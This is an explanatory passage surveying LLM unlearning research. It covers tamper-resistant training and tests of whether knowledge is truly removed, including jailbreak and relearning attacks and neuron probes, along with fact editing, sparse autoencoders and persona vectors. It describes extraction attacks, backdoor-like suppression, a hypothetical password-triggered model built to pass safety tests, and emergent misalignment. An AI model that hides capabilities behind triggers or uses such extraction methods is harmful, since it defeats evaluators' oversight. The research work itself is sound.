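CIR tries to leave an attacker nothing to repair. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed for open-weight models, instead rehearses the attack during training. Its objective is to minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_r × L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and the average covers several kinds of attack.

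The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round of TAR, a simulated attacker then fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps to recover the dangerous knowledge. TAR measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. It would be impractical to calculate exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original.

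The choice of the loss L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then recovered. They had more success maximising entropy, which is higher when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible words. With this loss, the model eventually resisted the simulated attacker at every step.

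Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many not used in training. It resisted attacks of hundreds of steps and did far better than 12 earlier safeguards at a similar level of general ability. But they assumed that the attacker has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps, and they did not test jailbreaks. They added some of the 26 attacks after these broke earlier versions of TAR, so new attacks may break the current version too.

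TAR also differs from removal because it tries to make the whole subject hard for the model to learn. A model that had never read about veltrane would quickly learn the 41 °C figure if someone trained it on that figure. A model that resists this training could still have the original knowledge in its weights.

### Has any lab used unlearning in a released model?

Researchers ran these experiments on open-weight models with about 1 to 34 billion weights, so the results are not evidence that any lab has used unlearning in a released frontier model. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 and xAI corrected Grok, none of them announced that it had used unlearning. But a lab could include an unlearning step in its corrective training without outsiders knowing.

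Labs may hesitate to use unlearning because they would have to maintain two models, an unlearned one for the public and the full one for approved security researchers. The public model might also fail on harmless questions closely related to the removed subject.

CIR took about 2.2 seconds per biology fact on a single chip, so removing a million facts would take about 26 days if the time grew in proportion. Sondej and Yang think collecting the facts is a harder problem than computing time. Covering biology and cybersecurity properly would take orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains, and most of the text in existing forget sets is harmless. Experts would have to write out the dangerous knowledge in simple sentences, and the finished collection would be too dangerous to publish.

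## How can one tell whether knowledge is gone or only hidden?

When the WMDP benchmark came out in March 2024, Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a system with a sufficiently low score was "very likely" safe. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models would lack the hazardous knowledge even if someone jailbroke them. Later tests have mostly contradicted that claim.

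A multiple-choice test checks only one way of getting a fact out of a model. Unlearning can lower the score to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, by disrupting any step the model uses to answer, including the last one, where it turns its answer into a letter. Someone may still be able to recover the fact by rewording the question, training the model a little more or adjusting a few neurons, so stronger tests try these methods.

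### Changing the question

A tester who can only send prompts can still learn a lot by varying them. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post by Gupta and colleagues, describes a controlled study of this approach. A model could appear on standard tests to have forgotten specific information, but the results changed when the researchers varied the questions and prompted the model strategically.

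*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) introduces WMDP++, a benchmark that tries to draw out knowledge a model appears to have lost. The model is first tested on the WMDP questions directly. The benchmark then records its highest accuracy across various attempts to extract the answers. Some attempts put related text or solved questions before the question, and others use automated jailbreaks. WMDP++ also adds boundary questions, which are expert-level and close to the hazardous subject but safe to publish.

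They tested RMU, NPO and three other unlearning methods: SimNPO (a simplified NPO), ELM and OrthoGrad. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B:

| Version of the model | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, best extraction attempt | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | not reported | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
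| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |

The RMU and SimNPO models score about a point apart on direct questions but 32 points apart under the best extraction attempt, which brings the SimNPO model most of the way back to its original score. A developer choosing between the two on the standard benchmark would not have seen this difference.

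A robustness score means little without a check on what else the model has lost, because every attempt to extract knowledge from a broken model will fail. RMU's result could be mistaken for removal, but the model also lost 20 points on MMLU and did no better than guessing on the boundary questions. When Diamant and colleagues used RMU to unlearn cybersecurity, Llama's MMLU score fell to 23%, so it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on almost any subject.

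RMU did better on Zephyr-7B, where the best extraction attempt reached 36.4% and the MMLU score fell by only about a point, but accuracy on the boundary questions still fell from 98% to 47%. Ling and colleagues had found similar damage when a hazardous question came first in the prompt. The boundary questions have no hazardous question before them, so that cannot explain the drop here.

Each subject has only 100 boundary questions, so the margin of error is about 10 points, which is small next to a fall of 51 points. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity ones but not the biology ones.

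More seriously, the extraction scores may overstate what a model still knows. Taking the best of many attempts favours lucky ones, and added context might help a model that never knew the answer. Diamant and colleagues recognised this problem and dropped one attack because the text it generated leaked clues. But their main results do not include the original model, or one that never learned the material, under the same attacks. Luck could explain RMU's rise from 25% to 28%, though it could not plausibly explain a jump from 26% to 60%.

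### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Testers who vary their prompts may not think of one that would reveal the hidden knowledge. A relearning test replaces this search with training. Testers retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about the others. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a careful version of this test, which Sondej and Yang later used to evaluate CIR.

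One can test this by retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If unlearning removed the information, that accuracy should stay low. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold those answers, the retraining may restore its answers about the other facts too.

The test works only if the model can't infer the held-out facts from the ones it is retrained on. Suppose one fact is that veltrane explodes above 41 °C and another is that it is unsafe to store at 50 °C. A model retrained on the first could work out the second, even if unlearning had removed both. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for facts that reveal little about one another, such as the exact years of different events.

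*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the study, lists the three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on plain statements of the wrong options for each question. The unlearning text covered every fact but did not use the test's multiple-choice format, much as a real developer would have documents about a danger but not the attacker's exact questions.

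Retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to 88% of its level before unlearning. None of the unlearning methods came close to halving accuracy after retraining, even at settings strong enough to start destroying the model. These facts came from pretraining, as most hazardous knowledge does.

### The recovered share

Accuracy figures from a multiple-choice test include correct guesses, which say nothing about knowledge. The recovered share leaves them out:

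recovered share = (held-out accuracy after retraining − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 27% afterwards, where guessing would score 25%. After retraining on some of the facts, it answers 55% of the held-out questions correctly. The recovered share is (55 − 25) / (60 − 25), or about 86%. Before retraining, the model seemed to have lost all but 2 of its 35 points above chance, but after retraining it scored 30 points above chance.

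Dividing 55 by 60 would give 92%. The two measures can differ by more than this, so it matters which one a study reports. For example, if accuracy started at 60% and recovered to 88% of that level, it would be 52.8%, and the recovered share would be 79%.

Using more questions also makes the estimate more precise. With 100 held-out questions, an observed accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true recovered share could be anywhere from about 58% to 100%. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to roughly 77% to 95%.

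### Why the test needs a model that never learned the facts

The formula assumes that a model with no knowledge of the held-out facts would score 25% after retraining. It might score higher, because retraining gives it practice with the question format and may teach it patterns in the answers, such as that explosion temperatures usually fall in a certain range or that the longest option is often right.

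Testers can find out by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts, like model C in the veltrane example. If that model reaches 33%, then 8 of the 30 recovered points did not come from hidden knowledge. Using 33% instead of chance as the baseline gives (55 − 33) / (60 − 33), or about 81%. If the model that never learned the facts also reaches 55%, the test has found no sign of hidden knowledge. A careful tester would also retrain the original model, because practice with the format might raise its score above 60%.

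*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely have such a control because pretraining is expensive. A few groups have come close by pretraining models on filtered data, but most unlearning studies start from a public model trained on unfiltered data.

Choosing independent facts is a partial substitute, and a data error gave Deeb and Roger some evidence that it works. For one of their four datasets, they taught a model random pairs of names and birthdays, then tried to make it forget them. Retraining seemed to recover the forgotten birthdays. A reviewer then helped them discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. When they corrected the data and reran the experiment, retraining recovered nothing. So the test does not always indicate hidden knowledge, and unlearning can apparently remove some facts.

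The correction also casts doubt on benchmarks that use invented facts, because such facts may be easier to remove from a model than those learned in pretraining. One of these benchmarks is TOFU, where NPO had its best results. Deeb and Roger saw this difference in only one dataset, however, and it is unclear whether the birthdays were easier to remove because the model had learned them late or because random pairs of names and dates have no connection to anything else it had learned.

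A relearning test seems right for a developer worried about misuse, even though it could fail a tool that removed every targeted fact. Suppose a perfect tool cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model and left a gap of exactly that shape. A little retraining might then let the model work out the missing facts from what surrounds the gap, but if so, an attacker could work them out too. An attacker could also recover the facts from a model that had learned the opposite of every true statement about Harry Potter, by noticing this and reversing its answers.

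The more troubling error is to conclude that knowledge is gone when it is only hidden. TAR trains a model to resist retraining, so recovering only a small share of the facts after TAR could mean either that they are gone or that the retraining failed. A tester can try other learning rates and other kinds of fine-tuning. If it is also hard to teach the model new facts on the same subject, that suggests the retraining failed.

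### Looking for the answer inside the model

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for hidden knowledge without retraining any models. Working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, they used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP and publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

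They first rescored the same questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter. Suppose an unlearned model gives "41 °C" a probability of 0.4% as the temperature at which veltrane explodes, and gives each of the three wrong temperatures 0.1%. It will almost never output "41 °C", and its choice of letter may be no better than a guess, but it still ranks the right answer first.

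The news site Infobae reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on more than half of the questions that the original model had got right. A model with no knowledge of the subject would get about a quarter of them right by chance, and perhaps a little more if the wording gave answers away. The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge, because a model that scored 49% would be among them.

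The study found two ways in which unlearning lowered the scores. The first resembles a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger, which here is text about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text but stayed only weakly active on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. The methods that did best on the standard benchmark, with low cybersecurity scores and little general damage, worked this way.

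With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the last layer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), reports that these methods made certain neurons 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active in TAR's case. Those neurons were already active on all text, so the damage spreads well beyond cybersecurity.

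Shone and Dunlap checked these explanations by reversing the changes. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is better evidence than the rankings alone, because a few dozen neurons could hardly have held all the missing knowledge. The rest of the network must have kept most of it.

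In another experiment, the researchers found that unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals in one overall direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. When they removed that shift from models unlearned with the K-FADE and CUT methods, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. Because their original scores were below 50%, these models would apparently have counted among the nine that looked more successful.

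The results suggest the standard benchmark rewards the wrong thing. Shone and Dunlap think a method that really erased hazardous knowledge might score worse on today's tests, because that knowledge is entangled with other subjects. They also doubt that a finished model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set does not cover. They did not test Anthropic's commercial models or check whether any of the unlearned models could help someone carry out an attack.

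### Tests that do not need the right answer

Ranking answers works only for questions with a known answer. Peleg and colleagues tried to detect knowledge of a subject from the pattern of a model's activations. They gave the model a question about, say, Harry Potter, and then the same question with the identifying details removed. For each pair they calculated

Δ = h(original question) − h(anonymised question),

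where h is the model's average activation at a chosen layer. The subtraction cancels most of what the two questions share, such as their grammar. If the model knows the subject, they reasoned, the differences should point in similar directions from one question to the next. If it doesn't, they should scatter.

In ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the differences clustered for Harry Potter and scattered for the invented authors in TOFU, who could not have appeared in any model's training data. On a measure of scatter that runs from 0 to 2, the two differed by 1.2 on average. The separation is very clear, but it is between a world-famous subject and invented authors. Hazardous knowledge that a model has half learned from a few papers would presumably fall in between.

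Predicting whether someone could recover unlearned knowledge was harder. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), then attacked the resulting models in four ways. Across about 45 runs, putting examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scatter. The correlation was −0.51, so scatter would account for only about a quarter of the variation in how well that attack worked. The direction of the relationship also changed with the type of attack. Scatter may help in choosing which models to test further, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the knowledge is gone, especially since a method that scrambles activations could produce scatter without removing anything.

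TRIAGE, a tool that Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, introduced, measures where unlearning changed the model. For a given collection of text, it calculates how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each weight:

F_i = average of (slope of the error with respect to weight i)².

It does this before and after unlearning, and reports the relative change:

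change = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%.

For a toy model with two weights, a sensitivity that went from (3, 4) to (3, 3) would have changed by 1/5, or 20%.

Ataee and Triantafillou make this calculation for the forget set, for harmless text on the same subject and for general text from Wikipedia. If unlearning is well targeted, the change should be much larger on the forget set than on the other two. They sort each result into one of four classes: almost no change, change concentrated on the forget set, change at least as large on the harmless text on the same subject as on the forget set, and damage to everything.

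Of the 12 methods tested, three barely changed Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP material. RMU was classed as concentrated on the forget set, with changes of 7.05% there, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on Wikipedia. The corresponding changes for a variant, Adaptive-RMU, were 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%, which put it in the class of methods that affect neighbouring text at least as much as the forget set. The neighbouring figures have margins of error of more than a percentage point, so the two methods may not really differ. Neither comes close to separating hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the harmless kind. The same method can also fall into a different class on another model or benchmark.

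In the same experiment, Ataee and Triantafillou also measured each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before and after unlearning. RMU left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged but multiplied it by about 100 on harmless neighbouring text and by about 10,000 on the forget set. A model never trained on those documents would still predict most of their ordinary words, so such a large increase looks more like the disruption Shone and Dunlap describe than an absence of knowledge.

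Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change in sensitivity does not prove that the knowledge is gone. A small change is also inconclusive, since a fact might depend on only a few weights. TRIAGE is most useful for catching a method that did almost nothing or that damaged far more than intended.

### What no test can establish

One recovered fact, with a proper control, proves that a model still held it, but no number of failed attempts proves that the knowledge is gone. A tester might retrain a model, ask it for 300 held-out facts in short-answer form, where lucky guesses are rare, and get no correct answers. The tester could then be 95% confident that this retraining would recover fewer than 1% of similar facts, but that figure applies only to this one attack. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier work in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after a single step of fine-tuning,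 or after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Testing with prompts alone would have missed the knowledge recovered by either method.

A developer could even deliberately build a model that passes these tests while keeping the hazardous knowledge. If the model answered hazardous questions only when the prompt contained a secret password, and was also trained to resist retraining, a tester without the password might find nothing. Backdoors can also arise by accident. In Shone and Dunlap's study, they were a by-product of ordinary unlearning, and the models that contained them had scored highest on the standard benchmark.

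Tests for hidden knowledge also cannot show how dangerous a model is. A few isolated facts left in a model may be of no practical use to an attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues warned that even a model that has lost every fact on the list may still reason its way to some of them from the chemistry or biology it kept. Measuring the danger requires testing whether people can do more harm with the model than without it, which is slower and more expensive than any of the tests above.

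Harmful tendencies are even harder to test for. Deeb and Roger's design needs separate facts, so that retraining on some does not teach the others, but sycophancy cannot be split into separate parts like this. Retraining on a few flattering replies would teach almost any model to flatter. A tester could instead check whether retraining makes the corrected model sycophantic faster than a model that never had the fault. Jain and colleagues did this with their story-writing models, which were so tiny that they could train their own comparison model. Chatbots are pretrained on a large part of the internet, which contains a great deal of flattery, so it is not clear that such a comparison model could exist for them.

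## Can the harmful part be found and changed inside the network?

Most unlearning methods adjust a model's weights to make it do badly on a forget set, without first finding the parts of the network that hold the content. Targeted editing starts by looking for those parts. For an edit to count as removal, the content must depend on the part being changed, and the model must have no other way to produce the same answer. That part must also do little else, or the edit will remove harmless abilities too.

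A researcher could test a set of neurons by switching them off and asking the model about veltrane. If the model no longer answers 41 °C, the neurons matter for that question. The researcher would then have to ask about other explosives, reword the question and run a relearning test. Researchers are good at finding parts of a network that affect an answer, but have had much less success finding parts that affect only that answer or that the model cannot work around.

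### Rewriting a single fact

The best-known fact-editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early language model, stored facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Using a procedure called causal tracing, they added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model could no longer answer "Seattle", then restored its original internal signals one at a time. Restoring signals from MLP modules in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, did the most to recover the answer.

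ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a module as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and W k is what the module recalls about it. To change a fact, the editor takes the subject's key k* and searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*),

where C records how strongly each direction appears among the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output also moves, by this fraction of the same change:

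(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*).

Suppose veltrane's key is (1, 1), where the first number measures a direction specific to veltrane and the second a direction shared by explosives in general. Another explosive has the key (0, 1). If C gave both directions equal weight, editing veltrane would shift the module's output for the other explosive by half as much as for veltrane. If C gives the shared direction nine times as much weight, the shift is only a tenth of veltrane's. ROME can therefore limit the effect on related subjects, but only to the extent that the model represents the edited subject distinctively.

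MEMIT, a successor from largely the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. Both methods replace one answer with another, so an editor who wants to delete the 41 °C figure has to choose a replacement. Meng and colleagues also found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's famous landmark, which need a second edit.

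Causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the layers where tracing located each fact with the layers where editing it worked, and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, the tracing results helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted this far better.

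A successful edit may therefore leave the original fact where it was and override it from somewhere else. Patil, Hase and Bansal found evidence of this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They used ROME to delete facts from the model GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rewording the questions and reading the model's intermediate signals. In 38% of cases, an attack produced a short list of candidates that included the deleted answer.

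Later work suggests that the location of an edit does matter if researchers choose it the right way. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues changed only the components that seemed to look up facts about a subject, instead of those that most affected the final answer. These edits had fewer side effects and held up better when the question format changed or someone retrained the model. The results are encouraging for targeted editing, but many of the facts were simple, such as which sport an athlete plays.

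A model can use several routes to produce even a simple fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could follow the routes. But blocking only some of the routes may leave the model able to answer.

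### Sparse autoencoders

For several years most researchers doubted that single neurons were worth studying, because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many patterns.

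A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery trained to separate these patterns. An encoder E turns the model's activation h into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder R tries to rebuild h from the list. Training reduces

‖h − R(E(h))‖² + λ × ‖E(h)‖₁.

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers on the list, so it penalises reconstructions that use too many entries. With λ at 0.1, a perfect reconstruction from two entries of strength 3 and 1 has a loss of 0.4, while one from ten entries of strength 1 has a loss of 1.0, so training favours the one with fewer entries. Each position on the list is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

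Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This shows that the feature affects the output, but removing a subject also requires finding every other feature that represents it.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models, using the WMDP biology questions as a test. Setting a biology feature to zero had little effect, so they had to set it to a negative value, which looks more like adding an opposing signal than removing the knowledge. Suppressing a single feature this way could make the model fail some questions with few side effects outside biology, but suppressing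 several at once to cover more topics caused side effects at least as large as RMU's.

A newer method leaves the model unchanged. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses features to detect when a model is about to reveal something it should have forgotten. The system, ARIA, records how often each feature is active during an answer and how strong it gets, both overall and in the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise, the original model continues as normal.

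If the detector misses 2% of the cases it should catch and the replacement answer leaks nothing, average leakage is at most 2% of the maximum. The false-alarm rate limits the damage to harmless answers in the same way. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, ARIA reduced accuracy to well below the level reached by the other methods tested, and the MMLU score stayed within 1% of the original. Three kinds of attack changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%.

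Those are good results for a filter, though both models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. ARIA is designed to suppress knowledge, and all of that knowledge is still in the weights. It may suit a company that hosts its own model, where it would work much like an output classifier with access to the model's internal signals.

The features are also less precise than their labels suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model got different features, and attempts to use such maps for practical work, such as lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, so an editor who trusted the label could remove too much or too little.

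### Persona features and persona vectors

Tendencies might be easier to locate than facts, since one internal pattern can affect many answers. OpenAI reported an example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on a subject such as health or car maintenance, the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

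The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after this training. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", had become much more active. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give more malicious answers, and turning it down made the badly trained model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

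The two steering experiments are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But the feature existed before the faulty training, which seems to have brought out a character that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate. The corrective training made that character less active, but the result gives no evidence that the character was erased. A model presumably needs some representation of such characters to write a convincing villain.

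Anthropic took a simpler approach in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study of "evil", sycophancy and hallucination in two open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. An AI model wrote pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence. The researchers collected answers under both and calculated

v = average activation when the trait is present − average activation when it is absent.

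This gives a direction for the trait without a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting some multiple of v from the activations while the model runs weakens the trait, and adding it strengthens the trait. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on various flawed datasets. The further a model's activations moved along v, the more of the trait it tended to show later, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

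Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced the trait but could also lower the model's MMLU score. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. If the vector already pushes the model towards the flattery in the flawed data, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer then removes the vector, leaving a model that has picked up less of the trait. This preserved general ability better than correcting the model after training.

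Adding the vector during training comes closer than steering to dealing with the source, because it affects what the weights learn. But the developer must know which trait to guard against before training starts, and the method can't remove a tendency the model already has from pretraining.

More recent work by Shone and Dunlap is consistent with OpenAI's result. They compared fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with their original versions neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. So the part of the network that causes a new fault may also serve older, legitimate functions.

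### Entanglement and rebuilt abilities

The problem of shared parts is most serious for dual-use knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing particular data and controlling what a model can do. They think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where someone can identify the records to remove. A capability such as designing a dangerous compound draws on broad knowledge of chemistry, so removing everything it depends on would also make the model worse at legitimate chemistry. This overlap also makes the side effects of removal hard to predict.

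Even a perfect edit might not be enough, because a model may be able to rebuild a harmful ability from harmless knowledge. Suppose an edit removes every trace of veltrane's explosion temperature, but the model still knows that four related compounds explode at 65, 59, 53 and 47 °C and that veltrane is next in the series. A model that can continue the pattern will arrive at 41 °C. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove either the related figures or the model's ability to continue a series.

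This is a different problem from hidden knowledge. A model that had never read about veltrane could make the same inference. So even after successful removal, the edited model could match that model exactly, pass a properly controlled relearning test, and still give a dangerous answer.

Barez and colleagues give chemical synthesis and cybersecurity as examples. A model that has lost one route to a harmful substance might work out another from what it still knows. They make a similar point about jailbreaks, which can exploit functions the model needs for ordinary work, and about values. They think values emerge from a model's broader knowledge, so deleting part of that knowledge cannot reliably correct them. They also warn that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures and that the performance losses from several measures can add up.

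This problem matters more in practice as models get better at reasoning. Continuing a series of four numbers is easy, but working out an unpublished laboratory technique from textbook chemistry is much harder, so removing the technique might delay an attacker considerably. Unlike entanglement, this problem will not be solved by better maps of the network, because an answer that the model works out when asked is not stored in any particular part.

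### Goodfire's claim that neurons are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenged the usual view of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern models have one main job and that researchers can study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He had helped establish the older view at OpenAI and in a well-known 2020 paper on image models.

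A famous example from that period was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

He argues that many other neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and gained related ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Superposition would instead group unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together.

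He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though each neuron in the smaller ones represented a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of a particular kind. This is his strongest evidence, but it comes from an image model.

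The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights. These figures are for neuron poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

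He cautions that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor counts and on what the auditor considers one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough indication.

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. thezvi objected that the two figures are not comparable. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since examined 500 of that model's 307,200 neurons, chosen at random, and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the tools and the standard for a single meaning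 have changed since 2023, so even comparing the 1.7% with the 70% does not measure how much understanding of the model has improved.

### Support and doubts

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the paper found that cutting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on a small share of its neurons at any moment. testingthewaters thinks some of this would hold for commercial models, but nobody outside the labs can check because those models' architectures are secret.

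Cammarata and Tigges both work on the Goodfire project, so outside support is useful. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This fits Goodfire's claim, although a neuron that never does this can still be useful for unrelated subjects at different times.

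Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The argument does depend heavily on the word "related". With enough effort, one can connect almost any two things, so a convincing test would require predicting what a neuron responds to before observing its responses.

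Other researchers had continued to treat the problem as real. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started from the view that neurons with several distinct meanings are widespread, and introduced a tool to describe each meaning separately. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) agreed with Cammarata on one point, finding that the groupings of meanings are not random and recur across different models. But it also found that people cannot yet fully make sense of these groupings, which still affect how models behave.

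Part of the disagreement may be about where in the network to look. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model compresses many concepts together in the residual stream, the running signal that layers read from and add to, rather than in the MLP neurons. If she is right, most neurons could be easy to interpret while the signal that passes between them remains hard to untangle.

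### What clean neurons would mean for removal

If Goodfire's claim is correct, the harmful part would be easier to find, but it could still have other uses, because a neuron with one clear job can contribute to recalling many facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the word "John" to answers about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge of the tool would also interfere with answering a question about the Bible.

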